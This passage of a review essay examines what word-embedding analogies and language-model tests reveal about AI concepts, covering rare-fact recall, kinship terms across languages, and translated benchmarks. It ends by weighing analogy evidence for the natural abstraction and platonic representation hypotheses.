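OLMo-7B's 84% accuracy in matching stars to constellations rules out a missing concept for most of the stars tested, and makes it unlikely that the model's concept of constellations is very different from the human one. The most natural explanation is that the model stores the information in a form the linear test can't detect, though unreliable vectors could also contribute. Other analogy failures could easily have more than one cause.

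### Does the model lack the concept?

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "long-tail knowledge" for information that rarely appears in training text, such as rarely mentioned people and places, niche expertise, and cultural facts with little presence online. The survey reports that models retain this knowledge less reliably than common facts.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that strong models often store rare facts but can't recall them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to continue, or to answer a question about the fact. They tested recall by asking four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig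 and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
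|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The gap between rare and popular facts is about five points for storage and 21 points for recall. When the model could reason before answering, its recall of rare facts improved by 20 points. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a large model lacks a rare concept.

GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when the question reversed the order of the original text (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). Reversed questions were no harder when the model could choose from a list of answers. Linzen had similarly found that reversing an analogy could greatly reduce accuracy in static embeddings. The causes are probably different, but in both cases a failure in one direction doesn't show that the link is missing.

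Missing facts are a much better explanation for these failures in small models than in large ones. The version of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a model has stored a fact is easy to pass, though. A model might finish a memorised passage about Boötes without being able to use the concept for anything else. The facts also came from Wikipedia, so even those from the least visited pages may be better represented in training text than a local custom or technical term that no encyclopedia covers.

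### Is there enough text for a reliable vector?

A model can also have a vector for a word without having enough text to place it accurately. Vallebueno and colleagues worked out how to measure this uncertainty in GloVe. If we hold the context vectors fixed, fitting a word's vector to the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts is a weighted regression, and statisticians know how to calculate the uncertainty of a regression. For word i it is

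Σᵢ = σᵢ² [ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼ vⱼᵀ ]⁻¹

The matrix Σᵢ on the left contains the variances of the word's coordinates, and σᵢ² measures how badly the vector fits the counts. In the brackets, Xᵢⱼ is how often word i appears near word j, vⱼ is the context vector for word j, and the sum covers all the words that appear near word i. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise. Rare words appear near fewer other words and have lower counts, so the sum is smaller and its inverse is larger.

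Suppose every vector has one number, every context vector is 1, and σᵢ² is 1. If a common word appears at least 100 times near each of 400 other words, the estimate of its vector has a variance of 1/400 and a standard error of 0.05. A rare word that appears 10 times near each of 25 other words gets a weight of about 0.18 for each. These weights sum to about 4.4, so the standard error is 0.47, more than nine times as large.

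This uncertainty can change the result of a test. Using American texts from the twentieth century, Vallebueno and colleagues compared GloVe with random guessing on four relations from SemEval, the data set Chen and colleagues used. GloVe scored higher than guessing on all four. But when the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in the vectors, the difference was statistically significant for events and their features (carnival:rides) and for objects and their typical actions (heart:beat), but not for opposites (dull:bright) or for people and their goals (painter:portrait).

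The method works only for words that appear near more distinct words than their vectors have numbers. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, only 36% of words met this condition when each vector had 300 numbers. Unless researchers use shorter vectors, the method can't measure uncertainty for the remaining words, whose vectors are probably the most uncertain. It also ignores errors in the context vectors.

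Researchers can't apply the same formula to a large language model, but they can check whether the training text had enough information about a word. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) did this in *LongTail-Swap* for 16 small models, each trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to correct sentences than to versions with two words exchanged. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" should be more probable than "The boat is sleeping on the mat".

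To check that each question was fair, Algayres and colleagues took one sentence from the training text and replaced the word being tested with an invented one, *blick*. They showed this sentence to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and asked which of two new sentences used *blick* correctly. They kept a question only if Llama passed this test for both words, so one sentence was enough for a capable model to answer every question they kept.

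The small models still did much worse on rare words. Accuracy fell by about 32 points from the most to the least frequent words for the models trained on 10 million words, and by 29 points for those trained on 100 million. Guessing gives 50% on this test. The text contained enough information, but the models had not learned it well.

The models trained on more text also did better on words that appeared equally often in each model's training data. This makes sense if a model uses what it has learned about other words to interpret a rare one. The result also suggests that the number of examples a model needs isn't fixed, so the thresholds for OLMo and GPT-J may not apply to newer models trained on far more text.

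### Is the relation stored in another form?

A network could store the fact that Arcturus is in Boötes in at least two ways. It could give Arcturus a vector that serves only as a label and use its other weights to look up the constellation. Or it could include a representation of Boötes in the vector itself, alongside other facts such as the star's orange colour. The network would then read different parts of the vector to answer questions about the constellation and the colour.

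Both networks could answer every question correctly but get different results on the linear test. If each star's vector contains its constellation, a formula estimated from eight stars can extract the constellation from a ninth star's vector. The formula fails if the vectors are only labels, because the first eight stars then provide no information about the ninth.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a small network can use the second method efficiently, because the length of its vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. Small networks that they trained on invented facts learned roughly this arrangement. To confirm this, they kept the feedforward part of a trained network unchanged and gave the subjects new vectors for a different set of facts. The network answered correctly, so the feedforward part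 had learned how to select a fact rather than the facts themselves.

Researchers don't know whether large language models do the same with constellations. According to Merullo and colleagues, how models answer such questions is an open problem. Recalling a rare fact might depend more on looking up a label, which would fit the star results, but neither study tested this.

The failures could also come from the tangent approximation that Hernandez and colleagues used to estimate the formula. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* instead trained a linear probe to match the model's answer probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, this probe found linear relations that the older method missed.

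The questions in that study had only a few possible answers, such as whether a sentence was in the past, present or future tense. Constellations are a harder case because there are many more of them, and a probe trained on thousands of numbers could memorise which star belongs to which. Researchers would have to test the probe on stars it had not seen in training. If it succeeded, the relation would be linear after all. If it failed while the model still answered correctly, the model would probably be storing the relation in some other way.

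### Is the model using a different concept?

A model might also make mistakes because it groups things differently than people do. Vega belongs to the constellation Lyra, but it is also part of the Summer Triangle, a pattern of three bright stars from different constellations. Dubhe is in Ursa Major and also in the Big Dipper. If a model consistently answered "Summer Triangle" for Vega and "Big Dipper" for Dubhe, its category would be something like "named pattern of stars". An unreliable vector would be more likely to produce unrelated mistakes.

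The broad properties that *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* found in the linear formulas may be an example. The matrix for a capital city's country and the matrix for a food's country both extract the property "country of X". People can use that property too, but they also distinguish a city's location from a dish's origin.

Some wrong answers are nearly right, and researchers need to exclude these before treating errors as signs of a different concept. In one of Newman-Griffis and colleagues' questions, the expected answer for "thallium scan" was *radioisotopes*. The highest-ranked answer was *radioactive substances*, which was scored as wrong because it didn't match the answer key. The vectors clearly contained relevant information about thallium scans, and the answer was mostly just imprecise.

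Another of their questions was "sodium acetylsalicylate is to aspirin as intravenous immunoglobulins are to what?" The expected answer was *immunoglobulin G*, a type of antibody, but the highest-ranked answers included *aspirin prophylaxis* and *low-dose aspirin*. The example pair had outweighed the rest of the question, so the sum was close to *aspirin*. This result doesn't show that the embedding classified antibodies as a kind of aspirin. Looking up the words nearest to *intravenous immunoglobulins* would give better evidence of how the embedding grouped them.

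## Whose categories are tested when concepts differ between cultures?

English speakers call a male sibling a *brother*, whether he is older or younger than they are. Hungarian speakers say *báty* for an elder brother and *öcs* for a younger one. If a model trained on Hungarian text has no single concept of a brother, it matches Hungarian speakers, but a test translated from English could still count this as a mistake.

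### Elder and younger brothers

*Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) compared the words for siblings in eight languages. The table shows five of these languages, with a dash where the researchers list no concise word.

| Meaning | English | Hungarian | Japanese | Indonesian | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sibling | sibling | testvér | – | saudara | sedulur |
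| brother | brother | – | – | – | – |
| sister | sister | – | – | – | – |
| elder brother | – | báty | ani | abang | kangmas |
| elder sister | – | nővér | ane | – | mbakyu |
| younger brother | – | öcs | otōto | – | – |
| younger sister | – | húg | imōto | – | – |
| elder sibling | – | nagytestvér | – | kakak | – |
| younger sibling | – | kistestvér | – | adik | adhi |

Only English has entries for *brother* and *sister*, and the other four languages also differ from one another. Javanese, for example, has separate words for elder brothers and elder sisters but one word, *adhi*, for all younger siblings.

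Other family words vary just as much. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) lists 37,370 cases, across 699 languages, in which a language has no word for a particular kind of relative. Many languages have no word for *cousin* and use several narrower ones instead, sometimes as many as 16. Northern Sami has separate words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother, all called *uncle* in English. Dialects of one language can differ too. According to Khalilia and colleagues, Algerian Arabic has a word for a younger brother, *maazoozi*, with no equivalent in Gulf Arabic.

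To see what this does to an analogy test, suppose a Hungarian embedding has two numbers per word, the first for gender and the second for age. *Báty* is (1, 1), *nővér* is (−1, 1), *öcs* is (1, −1) and *húg* is (−1, −1). The Hungarian words for man and woman are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Then

woman − man + báty = (−1 − 1 + 1, 0 − 0 + 1) = (−1, 1) = nővér

*Nővér* (elder sister) is the correct answer for *báty* (elder brother), because an elder sister is the female counterpart of an elder brother. But if someone translated "man is to woman as brother is to sister" using *báty* and *húg*, the test would mark *nővér* wrong. Each word is a reasonable translation on its own, but *húg* means a younger sister. The error would be in the answer key, since the embedding has exact parallelograms for both gender and age.

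Javanese uses the same word, *adhi*, for a younger brother and a younger sister. In a Javanese version of "elder brother is to elder sister as younger brother is to what?", the correct answer is therefore also the third word of the question. The standard test excludes the input words as answers, so no Javanese embedding could get this right.

An analogy may fail because the model's concept differs from that of English speakers, but in these examples a different concept would be correct.

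Models also make real mistakes with kinship terms. Khishigsuren and colleagues reported that leading translation systems turned "My brother is younger than me" into Japanese that meant "My elder brother is younger than me". Khalilia and colleagues found that Google Translate, translating into Javanese, turned a sister ten years older than the speaker into a younger sibling ten years older. Japanese and Javanese speakers would notice these contradictions. The examples are several years old, and current systems may do better.

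People can have a concept that their language has no single word for. English speakers know which of their brothers are older, and can say "elder brother" when it matters. It is also unclear when a phrase should count as a word. Khishigsuren and colleagues give "elder brother" as an example of a fixed expression, which would count under their rules, but the later study lists the English word for an elder brother as missing. A word-based analogy test therefore covers only some of the distinctions that speakers make, namely those that their language puts into single words.

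### What happened when researchers translated the tests

The older analogy benchmark was written in English and has many questions about American cities, so researchers who adapted it for other languages had to decide what to keep.

Grave and colleagues translated most of the family pairs into Hindi but dropped pairs such as stepbrother and stepsister, which become two-word phrases. They also added pairs that English can't express in single words. Hindi has *dādā* and *dādī* for a father's parents, and *nānā* and *nānī* for a mother's. These four words form an analogy that a Hindi speaker would find obvious, but both pairs translate into English as *grandfather* and *grandmother*. The researchers replaced the questions about American cities with questions about Indian cities and states in Hindi, and about the capitals of departments in French.

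Khusainova, Khan and Ramírez Rivera (2019) also included local knowledge in *SART*, a group of three test sets for Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Tatarstan in Russia. In the set based on people's ratings of how similar two words are, they replaced Harvard and Yale with KFU and KAI, two large universities in Tatarstan. To the analogy set, they added the capitals of Russia's republics (Kazan:Tatarstan) and the occupations of people associated with Tatarstan (Tolstoi:writer).

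Skip-gram vectors did worse on these local questions, getting 33.5% of the republics right and 40.5% of the world capitals, while GloVe did better on them, with 30.2% of the republics and only 15.5% of the world capitals. But Khusainova and colleagues kept only pairs in which both words were among the 100,000 most frequent in their Tatar text, so the set leaves out local names that rarely appear in writing.

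Ulčar, Vaik and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual Culture-Independent Word Analogy Datasets*, tried to avoid questions tied to one culture. They wrote a set of analogy questions in Slovene and translated it into eight other languages, including English, Finnish and Russian, with native speakers checking the translations. They replaced American cities and states with cities and countries, mostly in Europe. They also dropped currencies, because few appear often enough in current text, and added rivers (London:Thames) and animals (salmon:fish).

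Even the "culture-independent" questions included some rivers and cities that were too obscure in other languages, so the researchers replaced them with places closer to the speakers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in five of the languages with fastText, which builds word vectors partly from pieces of words.

| Question type | English | Swedish | Finnish | Estonian | Slovene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
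| Capital and country | 95.2% | 88.4% | 79.1% | 43.3% | 28.1% |
| Male and female family terms | 92.0% | 68.1% | 62.7% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| City and river | 44.8% | 28.5% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 5.9% |
| Animal and its kind | 11.7% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Differences between the languages can still cause errors after cultural differences are removed from the questions. Ulčar and colleagues found that many of the errors came from grammar, so the first row isn't evidence that Slovenes have an unusual concept of a capital. The Slovene name for a country often looks the same as the adjective, as in *Norveška* for both Norway and "Norwegian". The answer to a question about Australia was therefore often *Avstralska* ("Australian") instead of *Avstralija*. Another common error was to return the third word of the question in a different grammatical case.

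Researchers filter the questions even more when a test mixes languages. Brychcín, Taylor and Svoboda (2018), in *Cross-lingual Word Analogies using Linear Transformations between Semantic Spaces*, asked questions such as "*king* is to *queen* as *Bruder* is to what?", where the answer is *Schwester*, German for "sister". Average accuracy was 51.1% when both pairs were in the same language and 43.1% when they were in different languages. The six languages were all European, and the researchers kept only types of analogy that existed in all six and could be expressed in single words. The result is good evidence that relations can carry over between languages, but only for relations the researchers already knew the languages shared.

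The same limitation affects a mathematical result. To compare two languages, researchers often look for a matrix M and a shift b that turn each word's vector x into its translation's vector, Mx + b. In *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020) proved that the true mapping has this form exactly when it preserves the parallelograms that analogies form in the first language. To prove one direction, suppose king − man = queen − woman. Multiplying both sides by M keeps them equal, and b cancels in the subtraction. In tests on twelve languages, mappings were closer to this form when both languages' embeddings did well on analogies.

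But the proof assumes that every word has one translation. No mapping can send the single point for *brother* to both *báty* and *öcs*. Peng and colleagues also built their test set by translating word pairs from one language's analogy set and keeping those that matched a pair already in the other language's set. A Hindi pair like *dādā* and *dādī* is unlikely to be kept unless the other language has a similar pair.

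Researchers need shared questions to compare scores between languages, and they can't learn anything about Estonian vectors from a question that makes no sense in Estonian. But scores on shared questions don't measure how a model handles concepts that the languages don't share. An embedding that failed every culturally specific question could still score 100% on a set that left those questions out.

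### Finding the German Bill Gates

Researchers can also use vector arithmetic to look for counterparts in another culture. Peskov, Hangya and colleagues, in *Adapting Entities across Languages and Cultures*, tried to find German counterparts for American people, places and other things, and vice versa. A translator might use such a counterpart to explain an unfamiliar name, for example by describing the virologist Christian Drosten to Americans as "the German Anthony Fauci".

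The researchers trained word2vec separately on the English and German Wikipedias, treating each name as a single word. They then used a program that aligns two embeddings without a dictionary. To go from an American name with vector v to a German one, they looked for the German word nearest to

v − a + d

Here a, for America, is the average of the vectors for *United States* in English and *USA* in German, and d, for Germany, is the average of those for *Germany* and *Deutschland*. An ordinary analogy test uses a different offset for each example pair, but here the offset was always d − a. The method therefore assumes that the same offset separates American things from their German counterparts.

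Five Americans and five Germans also chose counterparts from their own cultures, with a short Wikipedia summary to remind them who or what each name was. The table shows what share of their choices appeared near the top of each method's list. The researchers used WikiData, a database of facts, to find names with the same kinds of entries, such as an occupation or a political party. The curated list consists of famous people and characters.

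| Direction and source of names | WikiData, top 5 | Arithmetic, top 5 | Arithmetic, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American to German, Wikipedia | 7.5% | 14.2% | 52.8% |
| American to German, curated list | 3.0% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| German to American, Wikipedia | 3.1% | 17.2% | 40.5% |
| German to American, curated list | 0.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% |

The arithmetic clearly does better than chance, since its answers could have been any word in the German or English vocabulary. But its first five answers left out at least three-quarters of the human choices. Some of the figures may also be imprecise, because those in the last row are all multiples of five, which would fit a total of only twenty human choices.

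For Bill Gates, people suggested Carl Benz, who founded a famous car company; Dietmar Hopp, who co-founded a large software company; and Andreas von Bechtolsheim, a German who co-founded a technology company in California. The arithmetic's top answers were congstar, a mobile phone brand; Alnatura, a chain of organic supermarkets; and GMX, an email provider. All three are recognisably German and related to business, but none is a person.

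Peskov and colleagues also trained a matrix on the human choices for the Wikipedia names and tested it on the curated list. For American names, the matrix placed 28.6% of the human choices in the top five, compared with 22.9% for the fixed step. The two methods did equally well on this measure for German names. With so few examples, this is only weak evidence that the step between the two cultures varies from one thing to another.

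Human choices are an imperfect standard too. Five German translators who knew American culture rated the suggestions on a five-point scale, and human suggestions averaged only between 3 ("related") and 4 ("similar"). The translators agreed only modestly with one another (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They all accepted Bavaria as the German California, but people struggled to find a German Superman, partly because Germans already know the American one. The choice also depended on the direction of translation. Berlin is the German Washington, DC, if the match is based on being the capital, but the American Berlin could equally be a centre of technology or film.

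Carl Benz is a good German counterpart to Bill Gates if Gates is mainly the founder of an industry, but a poor one if he is mainly a computer pioneer. A question about capitals is different, because *Munich* would be a wrong answer for Germany. Scoring a model against a single answer to the Gates question would test whether it weighs the parts of Gates's life the same way as the person who wrote the answer key.

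### Do translated words mean the same thing?

The differences extend beyond famous people and family words. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using dictionary translations and fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia.

Their method compares a word's neighbours in two languages. For English and French, the researchers take *beautiful*, find the 100 closest English words among the meanings in the study, and measure how similar the French translations of those words are to *beau*. For instance, *beautiful* has a similarity of 0.55 with *colourful* and 0.53 with *love*, while the corresponding French similarities are 0.22 and 0.32. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the English and French similarities, repeat the process starting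 from French, and call the average of the two correlations the word's alignment.

Two sets of English vectors, trained on different collections of text, had an average alignment of 0.53. This is the benchmark for comparisons between languages, and the table shows some of their average alignments.

| Meaning | Alignment |
|---|---|
| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
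| move | 0.14 |
| feather | 0.12 |
| branch | 0.12 |

Numbers, words for time and common kinship terms had alignments of 0.49 to 0.84, higher than those of words for things people encounter everywhere, such as water, branches and feathers. Whether a word refers to something concrete made no significant difference.

The result for kinship is compatible with the fact that many languages have no word for *brother*, because alignment measures the pattern of a word's similarities to other words. Suppose *brother* has similarities of 0.7 with *father*, 0.6 with *mother*, 0.5 with *aunt* and 0.3 with *friend*. If the Hungarian *báty* has similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 with the translations of those words, the correlation is exactly 1, even though *báty* means only an elder brother. *Öcs*, which means a younger brother, could have the same similarities and therefore the same correlation. Two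 languages can thus align closely on kinship even if they divide relatives into different categories.

Thompson and colleagues similarly attribute the high scores to a few dimensions, such as gender and generation, that organise most close family terms and restrict where each word can be. Parallelograms need the same regular structure, so the male and female family pairs popular in analogy tests come from one of the areas where languages align best. Good results on these pairs are a poor guide to results on words like *branch*.

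The researchers also compared 39 societies on 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people get their food and organise marriage. Languages spoken by more similar societies had better aligned words, even after the researchers controlled for shared history and distance. The relation was strongest for food and drink, time, animals and the body, and wasn't statistically significant for emotion, thinking, motion or basic actions.

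The vectors may reflect what people write about more than what the words mean to them. A Wikipedia with many articles about farming will place *branch* differently from one with many articles about banks. The main results held up when the researchers used film subtitles instead, which makes this less of a concern. Alignment also correlated with people's ratings of how similar translated words are, at 0.33 for 201 Dutch-English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese-English pairs. So alignment reflects differences in meaning that people notice, but it is too rough to settle whether a particular word means the same in two languages.

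In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis et al. (2023) compared meanings using Wikipedia in 35 languages and essays by 38,500 speakers of those languages who were taking an English test. They found that concrete meanings vary less between languages than abstract ones, which contradicts Thompson and colleagues, but agreed with them that all kinds of meaning vary with cultural distance.

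### How newer models adapt a story to another culture

A large language model learns from many languages, so it could in principle keep several versions of a concept and use the one that fits the situation. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, tested how well three models from 2025 adjusted to different cultures. They examined the models' answers, not their hidden states.

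In one study, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 60 English maths problems for schoolchildren into Hindi, Punjabi and Bengali for students in India, Sindhi and Urdu for students in Pakistan, and Sicilian and Italian for students in Italy. The prompt described an elementary school teacher in one of these countries and asked for a translation adapted to the students' culture. In one problem, the tooth fairy leaves Sharon five dollars. Claude's Sicilian version kept the tooth fairy but changed Sharon to Carmela and the dollars to euros.

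The researchers then traced what happened to all 6,489 names, foods, places and similar details. The three models handled a detail in the same general way, such as keeping it or replacing it with a local one, in 62.5% of cases, but they produced the same wording, after translation back into English, in only 33.5%.

Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with culture. Carmela is no more correct than other Sicilian names, and two teachers would probably choose different ones. Each model also produced only one version of each problem in each language, at a setting that adds random variation, so a second attempt might have produced a different name.

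The loss of variety is more informative. Suchdev and Lovato measured it with entropy, which is higher when a text uses many different names or foods about equally often:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in which a particular name appears. Four equally common names have an entropy of 2 bits. If the translations use only two names equally often, the entropy falls to 1 bit. Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of model and language. The models changed American details into local ones, but they repeated a smaller set of them.

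Other errors were more obvious. Bengali versions for students in India used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh, where most people also speak Bengali. Some versions turned an Easter egg hunt into an activity for Eid. The models also tended to replace names, foods and currencies but keep the American system of school grades.

The taka error suggests that the models associated Bengali with Bangladesh strongly enough to override the country in the prompt. It doesn't show that they lacked the concept of Indian currency, since a model could easily name the rupee when asked directly. The answers also don't show whether a model has a separate concept of a festival for each culture or one general concept with different details for each. Finding out would require testing the hidden states.

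### Too little text or no single category

A model can fail a test of a culturally specific concept because it has seen too little text about that culture, or because the test assumes a category that people in that culture don't use.

Grave and colleagues collected about 93 billion tokens of Japanese text from the web, more than for any of the other large languages they list except Russian. But more text won't give a model a common Japanese word that means exactly "brother", because Japanese speakers don't use one. Hindi does have words for brother and sister, according to Khalilia and colleagues, but there were only about 1.9 billion tokens of Hindi from the web and 40 million from Wikipedia. Adding the web text to Wikipedia raised accuracy on the Hindi analogies from 16.1% to 32.1%, so a shortage of text was evidently part of the problem there.

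Analogy scores can differ between languages even when the amount of training text is the same. Khusainova and colleagues trained Tatar and English vectors on 126 million tokens each. FastText answered 62.0% of the capital-city questions correctly in English and 32.3% in Tatar. The English text came from news, which mentions capitals often, and the questions weren't identical. Tatar also builds many forms from each word, so each form appears less often. Counts of how often a fact appears in training, like those discussed in the previous section, therefore have to account for the forms in which a language expresses it.

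Researchers can address a shortage of text by looking for more of it, or for a model that learns more from the same amount. But when people use different categories, researchers first have to decide whose judgments the model should match. They face this choice in studies of human judgment as well as in answer keys. For example, the adults who rated completed analogies for Liu and colleagues all lived in the United States, so a high rating shows that US residents found the analogy good. Nationality is only a rough guide to culture, as Peskov and colleagues acknowledge, because large countries contain many cultures and some peoples, such as the Kurds, live across several countries.

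For kinship, a fairer test would use questions written by speakers of each language and compare the model's answers with theirs. In Hungarian, the model should separate *báty* (older brother) from *öcs* (younger brother). In English, it should treat both as brothers but still keep track of which one is older when a sentence says so. A model that passed in both languages would match two groups of people whose words classify brothers differently, but a single score for how human its concept of a brother is would not show this.

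## Do analogies support the claim that AI systems will learn human concepts?

Hungarian and English speakers sort brothers differently, but both have words for trees, dogs and water. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, people share concepts like these because of how the world is structured, and many AI systems will learn them for the same reason. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed the hypothesis. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides it into three claims:

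- Abstractability: the information about a thing that matters far away from it is much simpler than the thing itself.
- Human compatibility: people use these simple summaries as their everyday concepts.
- Convergence: many other kinds of mind would arrive at the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict how it will turn the gears around it, you mostly need to know its angle. A tree can't be summarized by one number, but if you know an object is a tree, you can predict a lot about it without examining every leaf.

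In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) argued that if the hypothesis is true, it will be much easier to get AI systems to do what people want, because the systems will already have concepts of the things people care about. Suppose someone wants a machine to protect forests. If the machine has our concept of a forest, the person only has to pick out that concept. If its concept is closer to "large green area in a satellite picture", it might later protect golf courses, even if it passed every test that used real forests.

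*Convergence of abstractions*, part of a research agenda on AI safety, describes a more ambitious plan to find a system's representation of human values and make that representation the system's goal. The researchers call this "far from a sufficient plan" for building safe superintelligence.

### The argument from analogies

Anyone who treats embedding analogies as evidence for the hypothesis needs something like these premises:

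1. The arithmetic works.
2. It works because the model has found certain attributes, such as royalty and gender.
3. People use the same attributes.
4. The same is true of concepts that nobody has tested.

Tests of static embeddings support the claim that the arithmetic works, but mainly for word forms. Korchinski and colleagues' work on word co-occurrence provides fairly good support for the claim that attributes explain the arithmetic.

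A model's attributes can differ from ours. The king and queen parallelogram fits royalty and gender, but it also fits a pair of attributes that English has no words for. Direct tests of categories are better evidence. In these tests, models' results usually match people's judgments about the clear members of common categories, but match much less well on which members are typical.

Further evidence comes from words that cover two concepts. Many languages, for example, use one word for both *hand* and *arm*. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined 101 basic concepts in the vectors of NLLB-200, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. Pairs of concepts that share a word in at least three language families were much closer together in the model than pairs that never share a word. The averages differed by 1.43 standard deviations. So the vectors partly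 reflect how people in unrelated language families group concepts. But across all 5,050 pairs, the correlation between sharing a word and being close was only 0.13.

The step from tested concepts to untested ones has the least support. Researchers mostly test common words, relations with one right answer, and categories that someone has already listed. Results could easily differ for concepts that are rare, disputed or unnamed.

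### Human text and human words

Even where word embeddings match human categories well, part of the match is built in, because they learn from text that people wrote and represent words that people invented.

Word2vec has a vector for *queen* because English has the word, but none for "king or woman", since no English speaker needed a word for that. The parallelogram rule searches only human words, so even a wrong answer is a human concept. This test therefore could not detect a system that divided the world in a completely unfamiliar way.

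The text also contains the distinctions that the analogies are supposed to reveal. *His* appears near *king* and *her* near *queen* because English speakers already distinguish people by gender. A program that counts neighbouring words will learn this distinction whether or not other minds would find it useful. An embedding trained on astrology books might well learn that Aries is to fire as Taurus is to earth, because astrologers assign those elements to those signs.

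Large language models split text into pieces of words, so their vocabulary doesn't determine their concepts as directly. But they still learn mostly from what people write.

This objection shows that analogies are weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is false. Text will contain human concepts whether they are natural or peculiar to humans, so regular analogies are almost equally likely in both cases. Suppose the probability of finding them is 95% if the hypothesis is true and 90% if it is false. Someone who initially thought the hypothesis had a 50% chance of being true should then raise that to only about 51% after finding them.

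### Do models that learn from pictures find the same structure?

Models that learn from something other than text could provide better evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In this account, photographs and their captions reflect the same world, so models that learn enough from either should develop a similar geometry.

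To test this, they took 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten closest pictures in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. The picture's score was the fraction that matched, so two matches gave a score of 0.2. They averaged the scores across all the pictures.

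Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. But the agreement score reached only about 0.16, compared with 0.01 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

Their theoretical explanation uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), the same quantity that explains much of the geometry of word2vec. If a model learns which observations tend to occur together, then under certain conditions the product of two of its vectors approximates their PMI:

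f(a) · f(b) ≈ PMI(a, b) + constant

Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that neither leaves anything out. The events would then have the same PMI values in pictures as in text, so both models would learn the same geometry. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out a lot.

Colour comes closer to this ideal. One study built an embedding from how often colours appear together in photographs and compared it with language models' vectors for colour words. Both roughly matched how similar colours look to people. This is a good reply to the objection about human words, because the first embedding used none. But the photographs still reflect human vision, because digital cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

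*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that one family of models learns the same vectors, up to a rotation, from two kinds of data if both kinds show the same world and the training pairs link the same states of that world. These models learn by predicting one view of something from another. Ordinary text and photographs are not guaranteed to meet those conditions.

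Rotating an embedding space leaves every point's neighbours unchanged, but it can change which attributes the axes stand for. The points for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* have the same neighbours whether we describe them by royalty and gender or by the two attributes without English names. So even if two models give every word the same neighbours, this doesn't show that either model uses the attributes people use.

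Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, make a related distinction. Two representations are similar if they have the same neighbours, and aligned if the same directions carry the same information in both. They trained small models on invented languages that shared their abstract structure but had different words and low-level grammar. Models trained separately on two of these languages still had similar neighbours for translated sentences. But a single model aligned the two languages only if its training data included enough sentences that mixed them.

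### How much do pictures and text agree?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that measurements of this kind can make models look more alike just because they are larger, for two reasons. Longer vectors raise some similarity scores even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score.

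They corrected for this by shuffling the captions among the pictures, much as Fournier and colleagues shuffled word pairs to test analogies. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

The correction lowers a score of 0.40 to 0.20 if τ is 0.25. After it was applied, measures that compare the overall geometry mostly lost their trend. For one of them, centered kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They see this as refining Huh and colleagues' hypothesis rather than refuting it.

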